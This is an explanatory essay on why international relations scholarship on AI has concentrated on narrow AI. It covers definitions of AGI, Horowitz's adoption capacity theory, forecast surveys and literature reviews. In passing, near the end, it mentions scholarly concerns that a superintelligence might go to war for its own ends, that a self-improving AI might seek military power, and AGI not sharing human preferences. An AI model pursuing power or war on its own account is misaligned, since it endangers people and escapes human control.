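# Why research on AI and international politics has focused on narrow AI, and what that leaves unstudied

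## Narrow AI, general AI and the study of international politics

International relations (IR) is the academic study of politics between states and other actors across borders. Its scholars study why wars start, how governments bargain, and how power shifts when economies and weapons change. In recent years, a growing number have studied artificial intelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote that these scholars have "focused overwhelmingly on the impact of 'narrow AI'", which means systems that work only in specific domains. Far less research covers what would happen to international politics if AI matched people at most intellectual tasks or far surpassed them.

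Rendall and colleagues' claim is about emphasis, and it covers only research on how AI will affect the likelihood and character of war. Their notes cite dozens of works on war and very advanced AI, though many come from philosophers, think tanks and bloggers. They give no count of the literature, so the claim is best read as an informed impression. Sticher describes a different imbalance in *War and peace in the age of AI*, observing that most research on AI and international security is about military matters. Fixing one imbalance would not fix the other, because a study of general AI could be entirely military and a study of narrow AI could be about trade.

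### Four terms and where authors draw the lines

Narrow AI performs one task or a few very similar ones, as defined in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment whose advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. One example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Narrow AI can outperform people at its task, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses Deep Blue as an early case of superhuman performance. A military example would be a program that only identifies vehicles in drone video.

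General-purpose AI can perform many different tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and can then translate, summarise, write computer code or answer questions about chemistry. ChatGPT and Claude are examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a similar definition and classifies self-driving cars as narrow systems. A model that can attempt many different tasks is general-purpose even if it does most of them badly.

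Artificial general intelligence (AGI) adds a standard of skill: it does most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable people. Authors disagree about how capable those people must be. Rendall and colleagues set the standard at "the most competent humans". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at a well-educated adult, and one definition listed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) requires only the level of a typical human in most professions. The political scientist Lindsay, in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), calls definitions "all over the map". The disagreement has practical effects, because the same model can meet one of these standards and fall short of another. There is no agreed example of AGI, though a few researchers think it has already arrived, including Eddy Chen and colleagues, who argued this in *Nature* in 2026.

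Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap in ability might be like that between humans and frogs or fieldmice. No such AI exists, and they call it a theoretical possibility for now.

Mark Gubrud coined the term AGI in a 1997 article on military technologies, according to *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). Gubrud's definition required systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, separate how many tasks a system can do from how well it does them, a distinction that the word "general" tends to blur. Their grid is below, with placements from 2023.

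| Skill, compared with people | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT |
| Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none yet |
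| Superhuman: better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none yet (this would be superintelligence) |

The table places a general system at a given level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, so a model that excels at a few tasks can still be rated at a low level. The "none yet" entries date from 2023, and general systems have improved a great deal since. *A Definition of AGI* scored GPT-4 (2023) at 27% of its standard for AGI and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%, with the largest gaps in long-term memory.

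Researchers dispute even the division between narrow and general AI. Morris and colleagues class AlphaFold as narrow, but Bengio and colleagues count a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of that type to many problems in biology. Some class ChatGPT as general, but *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that most experts still regard it as narrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel to replace the two-way split with five levels of generality, the highest covering every human cognitive task.

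The significance of the claim that IR has focused overwhelmingly on narrow AI depends on how narrow AI is defined. According to Arsenault's (2023) review, Bhaso Ndzendze and Tshilidzi Marwala's 2023 book on AI and IR theory treated the AI systems then in use as narrow and general intelligence as hypothetical. On that usage, every study of an existing system is a study of narrow AI, so the claim is close to true by definition. If ChatGPT counts as general, the claim has to be checked against the research. Under the definitions in Rendall and colleagues' paper, large language models fall in between, because they are not confined to one domain but need not match the most competent humans at most tasks. It therefore helps to treat "general-purpose AI" as a separate category between narrow AI and AGI.

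### Two confusions

Economists use "general-purpose technology" to mean one that spreads through a whole economy, as electricity did. The term refers to where people use a technology, not to the range of tasks a single machine can do. Suppose a country's hospitals use one program to read scans, its ports another to schedule cranes and its banks a third to flag fraud. AI would then be a general-purpose technology in that country, even if it had no general-purpose models.

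Plenty of evidence shows that AI use has spread. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites European Union statistics in which more than 40% of firms in information and communication, and in professional, scientific and technical services, used AI by 2025. It also cites a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, in which nearly nine in ten reported that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business. Such figures would include a firm that uses AI only to sort invoices. An IR scholar who compares AI with electricity may therefore be writing only about narrow systems, and the comparison is not evidence that the scholar has considered AGI.

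The opposite confusion can arise when a researcher studies one narrow use of a general-purpose model, such as writing propaganda. Bengio and colleagues, reviewing evidence up to December 2025, found that AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content in experiments. That matters for international politics because governments try to influence foreign publics. But the experiments would have had the same results if the model could only write persuasive text. They don't show what happens when the same system can also choose the audience, write the software that runs the accounts, analyse the replies and advise the foreign ministry on its next negotiating position.

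In a similar military case, US forces used Claude, a general-purpose model, to support operations in Iran (Segal, *The AI Balance of Power*). A scholar could study that episode only as an example of faster military planning. Classifying the literature therefore requires asking both what kind of system a study deals with and whether its argument depends on the system's generality. Researchers who look only at the name of the model will overestimate how much work exists on general AI. Technical work is also scarce. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) screened 79,954 papers and found 12 that evaluate AI for statecraft.

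### Ideas from international relations

Most arguments about AI and world politics start from the fact that no authority stands above states, a condition IR scholars call anarchy. States still trade, sign treaties and mostly keep them. But if a rival secretly breaks an agreement to limit AI development, no police or court can force it to stop, and each side knows this when it signs. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could end anarchy by making itself the authority over other states.

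The balance of power is the way military and economic strength is distributed among states. Writers since the ancient Greek historian Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war, because a state falling behind may fear what its rival will do later. In AI, Segal describes a balance with two poles, the United States and China. The United States produced 40 notable models in 2024, China 15 and Europe three. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15%.

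Such figures are easier to collect than to interpret. Ndzendze and Marwala built an index of AI power from innovation scores, patents and technology exports. Arsenault objected that patents are not all equal and that software, unlike tanks, is invisible. Rendall and colleagues warn that if two governments cannot measure each other's AI, both may enter a war expecting to win it.

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. For example, a government might build a large computing centre to find weaknesses in its own networks. A neighbouring government knows that the same machines could search for weaknesses in its networks, so it builds a centre too. Both countries end up poorer and more nervous, though neither planned an attack. General-purpose models probably make this problem worse. Outside observers can partly infer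 what an air-defence radar is for, but they can infer very little about the intended use of a model that can do almost anything.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. Between nuclear powers it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. States hide missiles in submarines and move them around on trucks so that a first strike cannot destroy them all. Some analysts fear that AI could find those submarines and trucks, or make missile defence nearly perfect; others, including the political scientist James Fearon, expect countermeasures to work. Even without general AI, a narrow system that tracks mobile launchers in satellite images could weaken second-strike capability, which is one reason work on narrow systems remains useful.

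First-mover advantage is the lasting gain that a state gets from having a technology before its rivals. A six-month lead may bring little lasting gain if spies can steal the model or engineers elsewhere can reproduce it, but it may bring a great deal if the leading state's AI spends those months building better AI. Morris and colleagues think that the first nation to achieve superintelligence might have a substantial geopolitical or military advantage. The advantage of being first is less clear for AI at or below the level of skilled people, and depends on how quickly others catch up.

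### What general-purpose models can do in late 2026

In 2023 an IR scholar could reasonably treat language models as systems that produced text for a person to read, but by late 2026 that description is out of date. A November report from the World Internet Conference describes models that operate external software and databases, and agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. Several agents can divide a job, with one searching for information, another analyzing it and a third checking the result. On some tests, models match or exceed human experts' scores.

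The speed of change is clearest in programming. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in public software projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on it in October 2024, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), and Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% by July 2026. Evaluations of new flagship models now centre on long tasks that require action. The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and records the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. That length has kept growing, though METR regards its estimates beyond 16 hours as highly uncertain.

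These results do not carry over directly to foreign policy, because a software fix can be checked with tests, while a diplomat may wait years to learn whether a concession was wise. The World Internet Conference also finds that agents are not yet stable or reliable enough for complex real-world work, and its report excludes military uses. Even so, a government can now give one system a series of research, analysis and programming tasks that used to occupy a team, and it can run many copies of that system at once. Studies of single-purpose tools cannot capture how this would affect a state's power, because its laboratories, ministries and armed forces would all gain at the same time.

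AI also contributes to its own development. Rendall and colleagues point to the crucial role of coding agents in AI engineering, which could speed up later progress. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose answers implied an even chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and note that estimates have shortened quickly since. Segal reports that many leaders of the top AI companies expect current trends to hold, in which case superintelligence could arrive within three to five years, but that other researchers are more sceptical. Whoever is right, IR already has a problem, because many of its studies examined narrow systems and governments are now using broader ones.

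That leaves three questions. Why did IR scholars concentrate on narrow AI, and do their reasons still hold? Which effects on power and conflict go unexamined as a result? How could researchers study those effects when there is no agreed example of AGI and no example of superintelligence?

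## Michael Horowitz's 2018 study of narrow AI and the balance of power

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz asked which countries would gain military power from AI and how long they would keep their lead. In this influential article, he chose to study narrow AI and gave his reasons for leaving out AGI.

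### From AlphaGo to superintelligence

Horowitz placed AI on a spectrum from narrow to general. His example at the narrow end was AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go and could do nothing else. The general end was a superintelligent AGI that could solve a broad class of problems. He used "transformative AI" for systems in between, which can go beyond one narrow task but fall short of superintelligence.

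Horowitz's line from narrow AI to superintelligence mixes up breadth and skill, which Morris and colleagues later separated. AlphaGo is at the narrow end, although it was already better than any person at Go. An AGI that only matched capable people would be in the middle, along with much weaker models. ChatGPT, released four years after the study, belongs there too. By keeping to the narrow end, Horowitz left out both superintelligence and the general-purpose models that governments now use, though in 2018 there was little of that kind to study.

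### AI as an enabler

Horowitz's best-known claim is that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. An enabling technology of this kind improves many other technologies, unlike a missile, which damages a target, or a railway, which moves goods. Inkstick, an online publication, repeated the comparison when it criticized writers on AI and warfare for describing the technology too broadly.

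Horowitz described three military uses of narrow AI. It can steer tanks, ships and aircraft without a human operator. It can interpret information, as in Project Maven, a US programme to analyse drone video automatically. Several narrow systems working together might also help command a battle by analysing large amounts of data and forecasting events.

Horowitz's claim that AI is an enabler affects how scholars should study it. Most research on technology and international politics had dealt with specific, mature technologies such as nuclear weapons, which scholars can count. An enabler also changes power indirectly, through economic growth, and its military value depends on how armed forces use it. Horowitz therefore needed a theory about organisations as well as the technology.

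### Adoption capacity theory

Horowitz set out adoption capacity theory in his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, to explain which countries can take up a military innovation. He defines an innovation as a significant change in how a military organises itself and fights, so a new machine alone does not count.

Adopting a military innovation takes money and organisational change. The financial cost depends on the cost of each unit of hardware and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. The organisational change is difficult if a military must rethink its main task, or if the innovation threatens the standing of its leading people, such as fighter pilots in an air force. An expensive innovation that requires little reorganisation favours countries that are already rich and powerful. If an innovation requires a lot of reorganisation, the leading powers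 may fail to adopt it, and the balance of power can shift.

The aircraft carrier is his main example. Britain's Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but that navy was the best in the world at using battleships and saw carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for the battleships' guns. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships, and their navies transformed naval warfare by using the carrier as a mobile airfield. Copying them was hard even after everyone understood the idea, and the Soviet Union tried for decades without success.

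Horowitz wrote that no use of AI yet amounted to a military innovation, so he had to apply the theory without a completed case. He asked how AI might change fighting, which militaries could reorganise to use it, and how fast it would spread. He also acknowledged that arguments about military culture risk being circular, because it can be hard to tell whether an organisation is able to adopt a technology until it has tried.

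### Two scenarios for the spread of military AI

Horowitz did not know whether the most useful military AI would come from ordinary companies or from defence research, so he considered both possibilities.

Suppose narrow AI comes from companies. Firms want customers everywhere, competitors copy whatever makes money, and developers give some of their tools away, as Google did with TensorFlow in 2015. Companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore could lead or follow quickly, and their governments could draw on those companies. First-mover advantages would then shrink. If everyone's software were about equally good, states might compete by building large fleets of cheap robotic systems. Skill in using the technology would still matter. In 1940 Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, radios and aircraft, but Germany defeated France because it combined them better.

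Military AI could be hard to copy. A program that coordinates a whole battle may have no civilian counterpart, and even image recognition needs extra protection in war because an enemy will try to hack or deceive it. Training the best programs might also take more computing power than most countries can afford. In that case, competition would narrow to a few powers such as the United States, China and Russia, and an early adopter could keep its lead for longer. The ranking among these powers could still change. Horowitz suggested that a Chinese military more willing than the American one to trust battle-management software might shift power in the Asia-Pacific.

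Horowitz expected a security dilemma in either case. States would rush to develop AI because they feared falling permanently behind, or because they had to move quickly just to keep up. They would also tend to assume the worst about their rivals, because progress in AI is much harder to observe than an aircraft carrier being built.

Events have fitted the commercial scenario fairly well at the cheaper end of warfare. Horowitz now speaks of an era of "precise mass", and in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are We Ready?* he said that AI, the spread of precision guidance and commercial manufacturing have brought such weapons within reach of essentially any country. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, an interview with Horowitz and Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, Joshi gave an example from Ukraine. He said that an average Ukrainian drone pilot might hit the target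 15–20% of the time. With software that steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, the rate was above 80% after about half an hour of training. Joshi got these figures from drone operators and the software's makers, not from a controlled trial. Large-scale battle management is a harder case, and cheap drones are poor evidence of how fast it will spread.

### The reasons for leaving AGI out

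Horowitz's first reason was that narrow uses were the most likely to affect militaries over the next two decades, or until about 2038. The drones in Ukraine support that judgement, since their guidance software does one small job and has changed the cost of fighting. The US military's use of Claude for its operations in Iran counts against it, because models well outside the 2018 article's scope reached armed forces less than halfway through that period. This does not show that AGI is close.

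The reasoning also has a gap. Horowitz's claim was about which kind of AI was most likely to matter, but a less likely development can deserve study if its effects would be much larger.

His second reason was that experts disagreed about whether AI that outpaces people was near or centuries away. He illustrated this with a survey, writing that only 50% of AI researchers believed AI would be able to write a best-selling book by 2049, and 75% believed it would by 2090.

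The survey was Grace, Salvatier and colleagues' *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and Horowitz misdescribes it. Each respondent gave three estimates, for example the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average probability reached 50% in 2049. The result would have been the same if every respondent had agreed that the chance was exactly 50% by 2049. Only 27 people answered the question about best-sellers.

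Horowitz was right that experts disagreed, but he chose a poor statistic to show it. The same survey contains better evidence. It asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the pooled forecast was 30 years among respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia and 74 years among those who had done so in North America.

### How the forecasts changed

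Horowitz helped to run the next survey and co-wrote the paper on it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported the answers of 296 researchers, questioned mostly in late 2019. AI Impacts, a research group that worked on the 2016 survey, ran further rounds in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results of the 2023 round. The best-seller dates for those two rounds come from The Decoder, a technology news site, and from AI Impacts.

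| Survey | Even odds that AI can write a best-seller | Even odds of AI better than people at all or nearly all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2049 | 2061 |
| 2019 | 2034 | 2060 |
| 2022 | about 2038 | 2060 |
| 2023 | about 2030 | 2047 |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. In the last column, the 2019 survey used the easier standard of beating the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Zhang and colleagues also give the 2016 forecast for best-sellers as 2059, not 2049, perhaps because they pooled the answers differently. Still, the best-seller forecast moved about 19 years earlier in seven years, while the forecast for all tasks hardly moved until 2023.

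IT之家's Chinese news report *AI挤压作家收入* (2026) describes a study in which Tuhin Chakrabarty's research team ran an AI detector over 14,419 novels, randomly sampled from popular self-published genre fiction sold on Amazon between 2023 and March 2026. AI had written at least a quarter of the text in about 20% of the novels, and about a third of new entries on best-seller lists contained some AI text. Rogelberg's *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (2026) also reports thousands of self-published Amazon books that were at least half AI-generated.

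The survey asked about a slightly different milestone, a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* list. A person may also have plotted and edited a book that contains AI text. But readers are already buying these books in large numbers, and 2049 now looks far too late. A model can write popular fiction and still be poor at many other tasks, so the best-seller forecast was never a good guide to when AGI would come, and its being too late doesn't mean AGI will also arrive early.

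A more relevant number in the 2016 survey Horowitz cited is its pooled forecast, which gave a 10% chance that AI would outperform people at every task within nine years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years. This implies a probability of between 10% and 50% that AGI would arrive by the end of the two decades he was writing about. Those odds are a reasonable basis for writing one article about narrow AI, but a much weaker basis for a whole field to focus on it.

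These dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put the 50% date 17 years away, while those given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Asking about automating every *occupation* instead of every task moved the date from 2047 to 2116, although the two achievements should be nearly the same.

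Experts still disagree in 2026 about when AGI will arrive, but some, including many AI company leaders, now expect it well before 2038. The disagreement has therefore become a reason to study several possible futures, since scholars who wait for experts to agree may have to wait until AGI exists.

### Applying the theory to two systems

Comparing two very different systems on cost and organisation can show how much Horowitz's argument depends on AI being narrow.

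Many countries should be able to adopt a system like Project Maven, which Horowitz discussed, so being first should bring only a brief advantage. Training an image-recognition program takes a lot of computing power, but running the finished program takes far less, and it can spread like other software. Companies pay for much of the research, because recognising a truck in drone footage is much the same task as tagging holiday photos. Adopting the system also causes little organisational disruption, since analysts get through their video faster and no high-ranking group loses its position.

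A defence ministry might give a general agent the work of a planning staff. The agent would read intelligence reports, draft plans and check them against fuel and ammunition stocks. It would also do research, for example on detecting submarines.

Cost is harder to assess for an AI agent, because one copy may be cheap to run but a ministry gains more from a thousand copies working day and night. A country with more chips can get more staff work and research out of the same model, so computing power still matters after training. This favours the United States, which has a large lead in AI chips.

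A commercial origin is also a less reliable sign that the technology will spread. A company can rent out an agent without handing over the model, and the company or its government can cut a customer off, so foreign armed forces might have access to an excellent agent in peacetime and lose it in a crisis. But rivals may be able to copy the technology. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, argued that the Chinese company DeepSeek showed followers could catch up in about three months through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. If that remains possible, the commercial scenario could still hold for general agents, at least among countries with enough chips.

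An agent that did most of a staff's work would require much more organisational change than Maven. Officers learn to command partly by doing staff work, and their superiors judge them on it. Horowitz expected even semi-autonomous battle-management systems to require new specialisms and changes in recruitment, training and promotion, and this agent would require larger changes. A large, successful military might restrict it to formatting briefings, while a younger force might rebuild its headquarters around it.

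A laboratory can use AI agents for research without changing who commands a ship. But the navy still has to adopt each new invention. If the agents invent a better submarine detector, the navy has to buy it, trust it and change its tactics.

Horowitz's main conclusion, that inventing a technology and gaining power from it are separate achievements, therefore still holds. His warning that a leading military may adopt AI too slowly applies even more strongly to the staff agent than to Maven. His concern about misjudging rivals also still applies, since an outsider may know which model a ministry has bought but not how much of the ministry's work the model does. The conclusion that commercial AI spreads quickly holds only if other countries can get comparable models and the chips to run them.

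Two of Horowitz's assumptions hold up less well for general AI. One is that people must do the reorganising that a new technology requires, as they did in all of his historical cases. People had to redesign factories to use electricity, but a general agent can write training courses, update old software and suggest a new structure for a headquarters. This might make the agent easier for a military to adopt, although senior officers could still reject its advice.

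The theory also measures first-mover advantage by how long others need to copy an innovation. If agents speed up AI research, the leader may already have a better model by the time a rival copies this year's. Horowitz touched on this in 2018, writing that being first to AGI would matter as a distinct goal only if it brought a clear reward, such as locking in economic or military leadership. He thought such a large lead unlikely, but he put AGI outside the article's scope and did not argue the point in detail.

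### Horowitz's later work on AGI

Horowitz later worked on emerging military capabilities as a deputy assistant secretary of defense in the Biden administration. In another essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he maintained that AI's general-purpose character will limit first-mover advantages in most uses. He later addressed AGI more directly, including as a series editor of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

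In the ChinaTalk interview, he extended his argument about adoption to AGI. He doubted that AGI would arrive at a single moment, partly because people tend to stop calling something AI once computers can do it, and he thought capabilities might just keep growing. He also objected to treating a technical breakthrough as if a government had already adopted it. He worried that American companies would lead in AI while the US government lagged in using it, and that China might develop the technology later but benefit from it sooner. For similar reasons, he thought it very unlikely that a state would launch a surprise attack to stop a rival's AGI, since the attacker would have to be almost certain that coming second meant defeat.

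Horowitz accepted that AGI could matter a great deal. If it were like having 10,000 tireless Einsteins, he said, it could produce aircraft that are harder to see on radar, batteries good enough for directed-energy weapons, or new ways to find submarines. Nobody could predict which of these would come, or when.

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026) rejects this kind of continuity. Zweibelson expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade and cause "immediate and total disruption" to strategic thought, and argues that conventional military frameworks cannot contain or manage AGI. If the disruption were immediate, no military would have time to reorganise, and adoption capacity theory would have little left to explain. Horowitz has better historical evidence, with many cases in which organisations were slow to use a new technology, but none of those technologies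 could do the work of a planning staff.

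## What reviews of the literature found

Horowitz left AGI out of a single article. Four useful literature reviews from 2023 and 2024 offer some evidence on whether other scholars did the same. The evidence is indirect, because the reviews covered what IR scholars had learned about AI, and none measured how much of the research was about narrow systems.

### What the reviewers covered

In *Security Politics and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Bahcecik looked at how scholars define AI, what good it might do in fields such as public health, how it could change war, and how the major powers compete over it. Bahcecik worked from "a pre-selected set of articles" but didn't explain who selected them or on what grounds. The paper says it is not a systematic review, in which the reviewer publishes the search terms and the rules for including a text. The set included four works in French.

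*AI IR* (Baele, Bukhari and colleagues, 2024) is a forum, or set of short linked essays, in the journal *International Studies Review*. In its introduction, *Charting AI IR*, Baele and Bukhari sort existing research into three strands: war, international law and norms, and strategy (including the balance of power). They leave out work on the global economy as beyond their scope, and they don't describe a method for choosing texts. The four essays that follow cover uncertainty about future battlefields, faked content, machine and human strategists, and global governance.

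In *AI Technologies and International Relations* (2024), Ingvild Bode, who directs the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, asks whether IR scholars need new concepts to study AI. Her review is a personal reading of the field, again without a search method. She finds four established themes: the balance of power, governance, disinformation and ethics. She also finds three emerging ones: rethinking what technology is, criticising the idea of an AI arms race, and studying technology companies and poorer countries, which earlier work on the great powers tended to overlook.

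Sticher's 2024 reflective essay is more an argument about the field than a survey of it. She begins with the technology's shift from "predefined narrow applications to more capable general-purpose models" and ends with open questions and a research agenda for IR scholars.

### What they concluded

Nearly all the scholars Bahcecik read thought that AI would matter a great deal for security, but disagreed about how. Frank Hoffman counted it as the seventh military revolution since the rise of the modern state system. Kenneth Payne recognised only two revolutions in strategy, the evolution of the human mind and now AI. Ash Rossiter thought that people were overestimating AI's immediate contribution to war. Bahcecik concluded that the field needed more critical work on how AI was already changing armies, privacy and democratic government, and less speculation about its dangers.

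Baele and Bukhari concluded more firmly that AI mostly deepens existing inequalities of power. They expect the states that dominate today to gain most from military AI. States with a technological lead have had the most influence over what the talks on autonomous weapons have and haven't achieved, while much of Africa, Asia and Latin America has been absent. Because a few countries hold most of the technology, smaller states come under pressure to align with the United States or China. Eugenio Garcia, a Brazilian diplomat who wrote the forum's last essay, adds that armies will probably use AI weapons first in poorer countries, where distant wars make convenient testing grounds.

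One of the forum's own essays conflicts with this. Stephane Baele argues that deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or texts made with AI) suit weak actors because they are cheap and do the most damage in open and divided societies. He describes a simulation in which a non-state armed group used fake evidence to push the United States and China to the brink of war. The cheap, precise drones used in Ukraine also fit poorly with the forum's main conclusion, which applies better to expensive systems. That conclusion is also based on tools that states add to their existing forces, so it is weak evidence about AI that could also do a country's research.

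The reviewers also disagree about whether AI will leave governments better informed. Sticher expects decision-makers to have better information about what their adversaries intend and do, despite the current worry about disinformation. Baele expects faked satellite pictures and documents to make governments misjudge one another. Rendall and colleagues think AGI might help governments monitor arms control agreements, but that hidden cyberattacks might leave a state unaware that an enemy had already crippled its defences. These predictions are partly about different things, since a government could get much better at tracking its rival's tanks while getting worse at judging its rival's AI. It is still unclear which of these matters more to the risk of war.

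Bode's main finding is that scholars of strategy have mostly kept their old theories and added AI to them as one more source of power. They tend to treat technology either as a neutral tool or as a force with its own logic, which states can only adapt to. She prefers work on how people and institutions shape a technology as they design and use it. By her measure, a study of AGI would still be conventional if it pictured AGI as a prize in an arms race, while a study of how engineers' choices affect a targeting program could be quite new.

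### Where general AI appears in the reviews

Bahcecik gives the most direct support for the claim that IR has concentrated on narrow AI. Bahcecik found that authors are less sure about the effects of AGI and "often limit discussion to the existing, narrow applications of AI". This is much weaker than saying that IR has focused overwhelmingly on narrow AI.

Baele and Bukhari open with a survey of 480 AI researchers, in which 73% thought AI automation was likely to change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. More than a third thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century on the scale of all-out nuclear war. None of the essays works out how such a catastrophe might happen. Garcia comes closest, writing in one sentence that countries may need to coordinate if someone builds AGI that does not share human preferences.

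General-purpose models get more attention in Payne's essay, which describes how quickly they changed his mind about machines and strategy. He had argued that machines would be good at tactics, which often come down to movement, firepower and supply, but poor at strategy, which depends on understanding what other people want. A year earlier, he writes, he would have stopped there. But language models had since begun to produce realistic prose, and he came to think that machines might soon have some way of working out what others intend. When he asked GPT-3 about the future of naval warfare, its first answer favoured submarines, but its second did not choose between submarines and surface ships. He still thought that such an inconsistent model could help strategists by suggesting options and challenging accepted wisdom. He also thought that a language model linking several specialised systems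 might lead to more general AI.

None of the seven themes in Bode's review is AGI. She does discuss language models, mainly because the release of ChatGPT in 2022 led governments and international organisations to do more to regulate AI.

### Has anyone measured the gap?

There appears to be no published count of how much IR research deals with narrow AI. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in International Trade* does comparable work in another field, analysing 544 Scopus-indexed publications from 2010 to 2025 to find the leading authors, journals and keywords. The screening of nearly 80,000 papers mentioned earlier was far larger, but its purpose was to find evaluations of AI in statecraft, and most IR scholarship doesn't test AI systems.

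The claim therefore rests on scholars' reading of the literature. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly reported that AGI's effect on competition between the United States and China had received "comparatively less rigorous attention", despite much discussion (CNAS 2026). This is partly a complaint about quality, which counting publications could not confirm, because a field could publish a hundred careless articles on AGI and still lack rigorous work.

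The reviewers' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they have read many of the same things. Baele and Bukhari, Bode, and Rendall and colleagues all cite Horowitz, Payne and James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear risk. Bahcecik also covers Payne and Johnson. The latest review came out in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks and before most of the recent IR writing on AGI, so even a description that was accurate then could be out of date two years later.

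The reviews support the more modest claim that AGI was not a recognised branch of IR research by 2024, but this does not mean that the rest of the research was overwhelmingly about narrow AI. Some of it hardly depends on the type of system. Bahcecik describes work by Jinghan Zeng on how treating AI as a security matter could isolate Chinese researchers from foreign partners, and work by Stephanie Petrella and co-authors on why the Russian government gave its leading role in AI to state-owned banks such as Sberbank instead of the technology company Yandex. Both are studies of politics, and their arguments would still hold if the technology changed.

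### Early work on AGI and world politics

A few scholars took up general AI early. Kareem Ayoub and Payne published "Strategy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2016, two years before Horowitz's article. They examined how AI would affect human decisions in war, then the military potential of narrow systems, and only at the end the more distant prospect of general AI. Payne's later book follows much the same order. According to a review from NDU Press (2019), the US National Defense University's publisher, the book's last part moves from tactical AI, which he thought would favour the attacker, to how a hypothetical AGI would change strategy.

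In a 2019 chapter, Maurizio Tinnirello applied offensive realism to AI and global hegemony. Offensive realism holds that great powers seek dominance because they can never be sure of one another's intentions. Rendall and colleagues cite him for the idea that superintelligence could let one state rule the rest. The chapter appeared in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, a collection edited by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for CRC Press, where few IR scholars would have come across it. The same book has a chapter by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger on why a self-improving AI might seek military power.

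John Draper proposed a peace treaty as an answer to superintelligence. He saw two dangers in a world that still accepts war as normal: a state might use a superintelligence to conquer the world, or the superintelligence might go to war for itself. Draper (2020), in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, wrote that this "may constitute" a catastrophic risk to humanity. He posted the paper on SocArXiv, a site for social science drafts, and on the online forum LessWrong. A revised version by Carayannis and Draper (2022), *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, appeared in the "Open Forum" section of the journal *AI & Society*. In its abstract, the danger is a catastrophic risk, without the "may". Anarchy is also a problem for the proposal, since a state tempted to conquer the world would have an obvious reason to break the treaty.

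Ayoub and Payne's article was the only one of these early works to appear in an established strategy journal, and it discussed general AI last. Anyone who searched only the main IR journals would miss most of the others and overestimate the gap.

### How a count would work

A count should therefore cover IR and security journals, such as *International Security*, *International Organization*, *International Studies Review*, the *Journal of Strategic Studies* and *Survival*. It should also cover other publications, including think-tank reports, edited books and journals such as *AI & Society*. Reporting the two groups separately would show whether IR scholars were ignoring AGI or publishing on it elsewhere.

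A search covering 2016 to 2026 would take in Ayoub and Payne's article and the arrival of general-purpose models. Publication dates can mislead. Payne's forum essay came out in June 2024, but the language model he questioned, GPT-3, was already dated. Researchers should therefore record submission dates where journals print them. The search terms should include "autonomous weapons" and "automation", because Bahcecik found that security scholars often use these terms and "AI" interchangeably.

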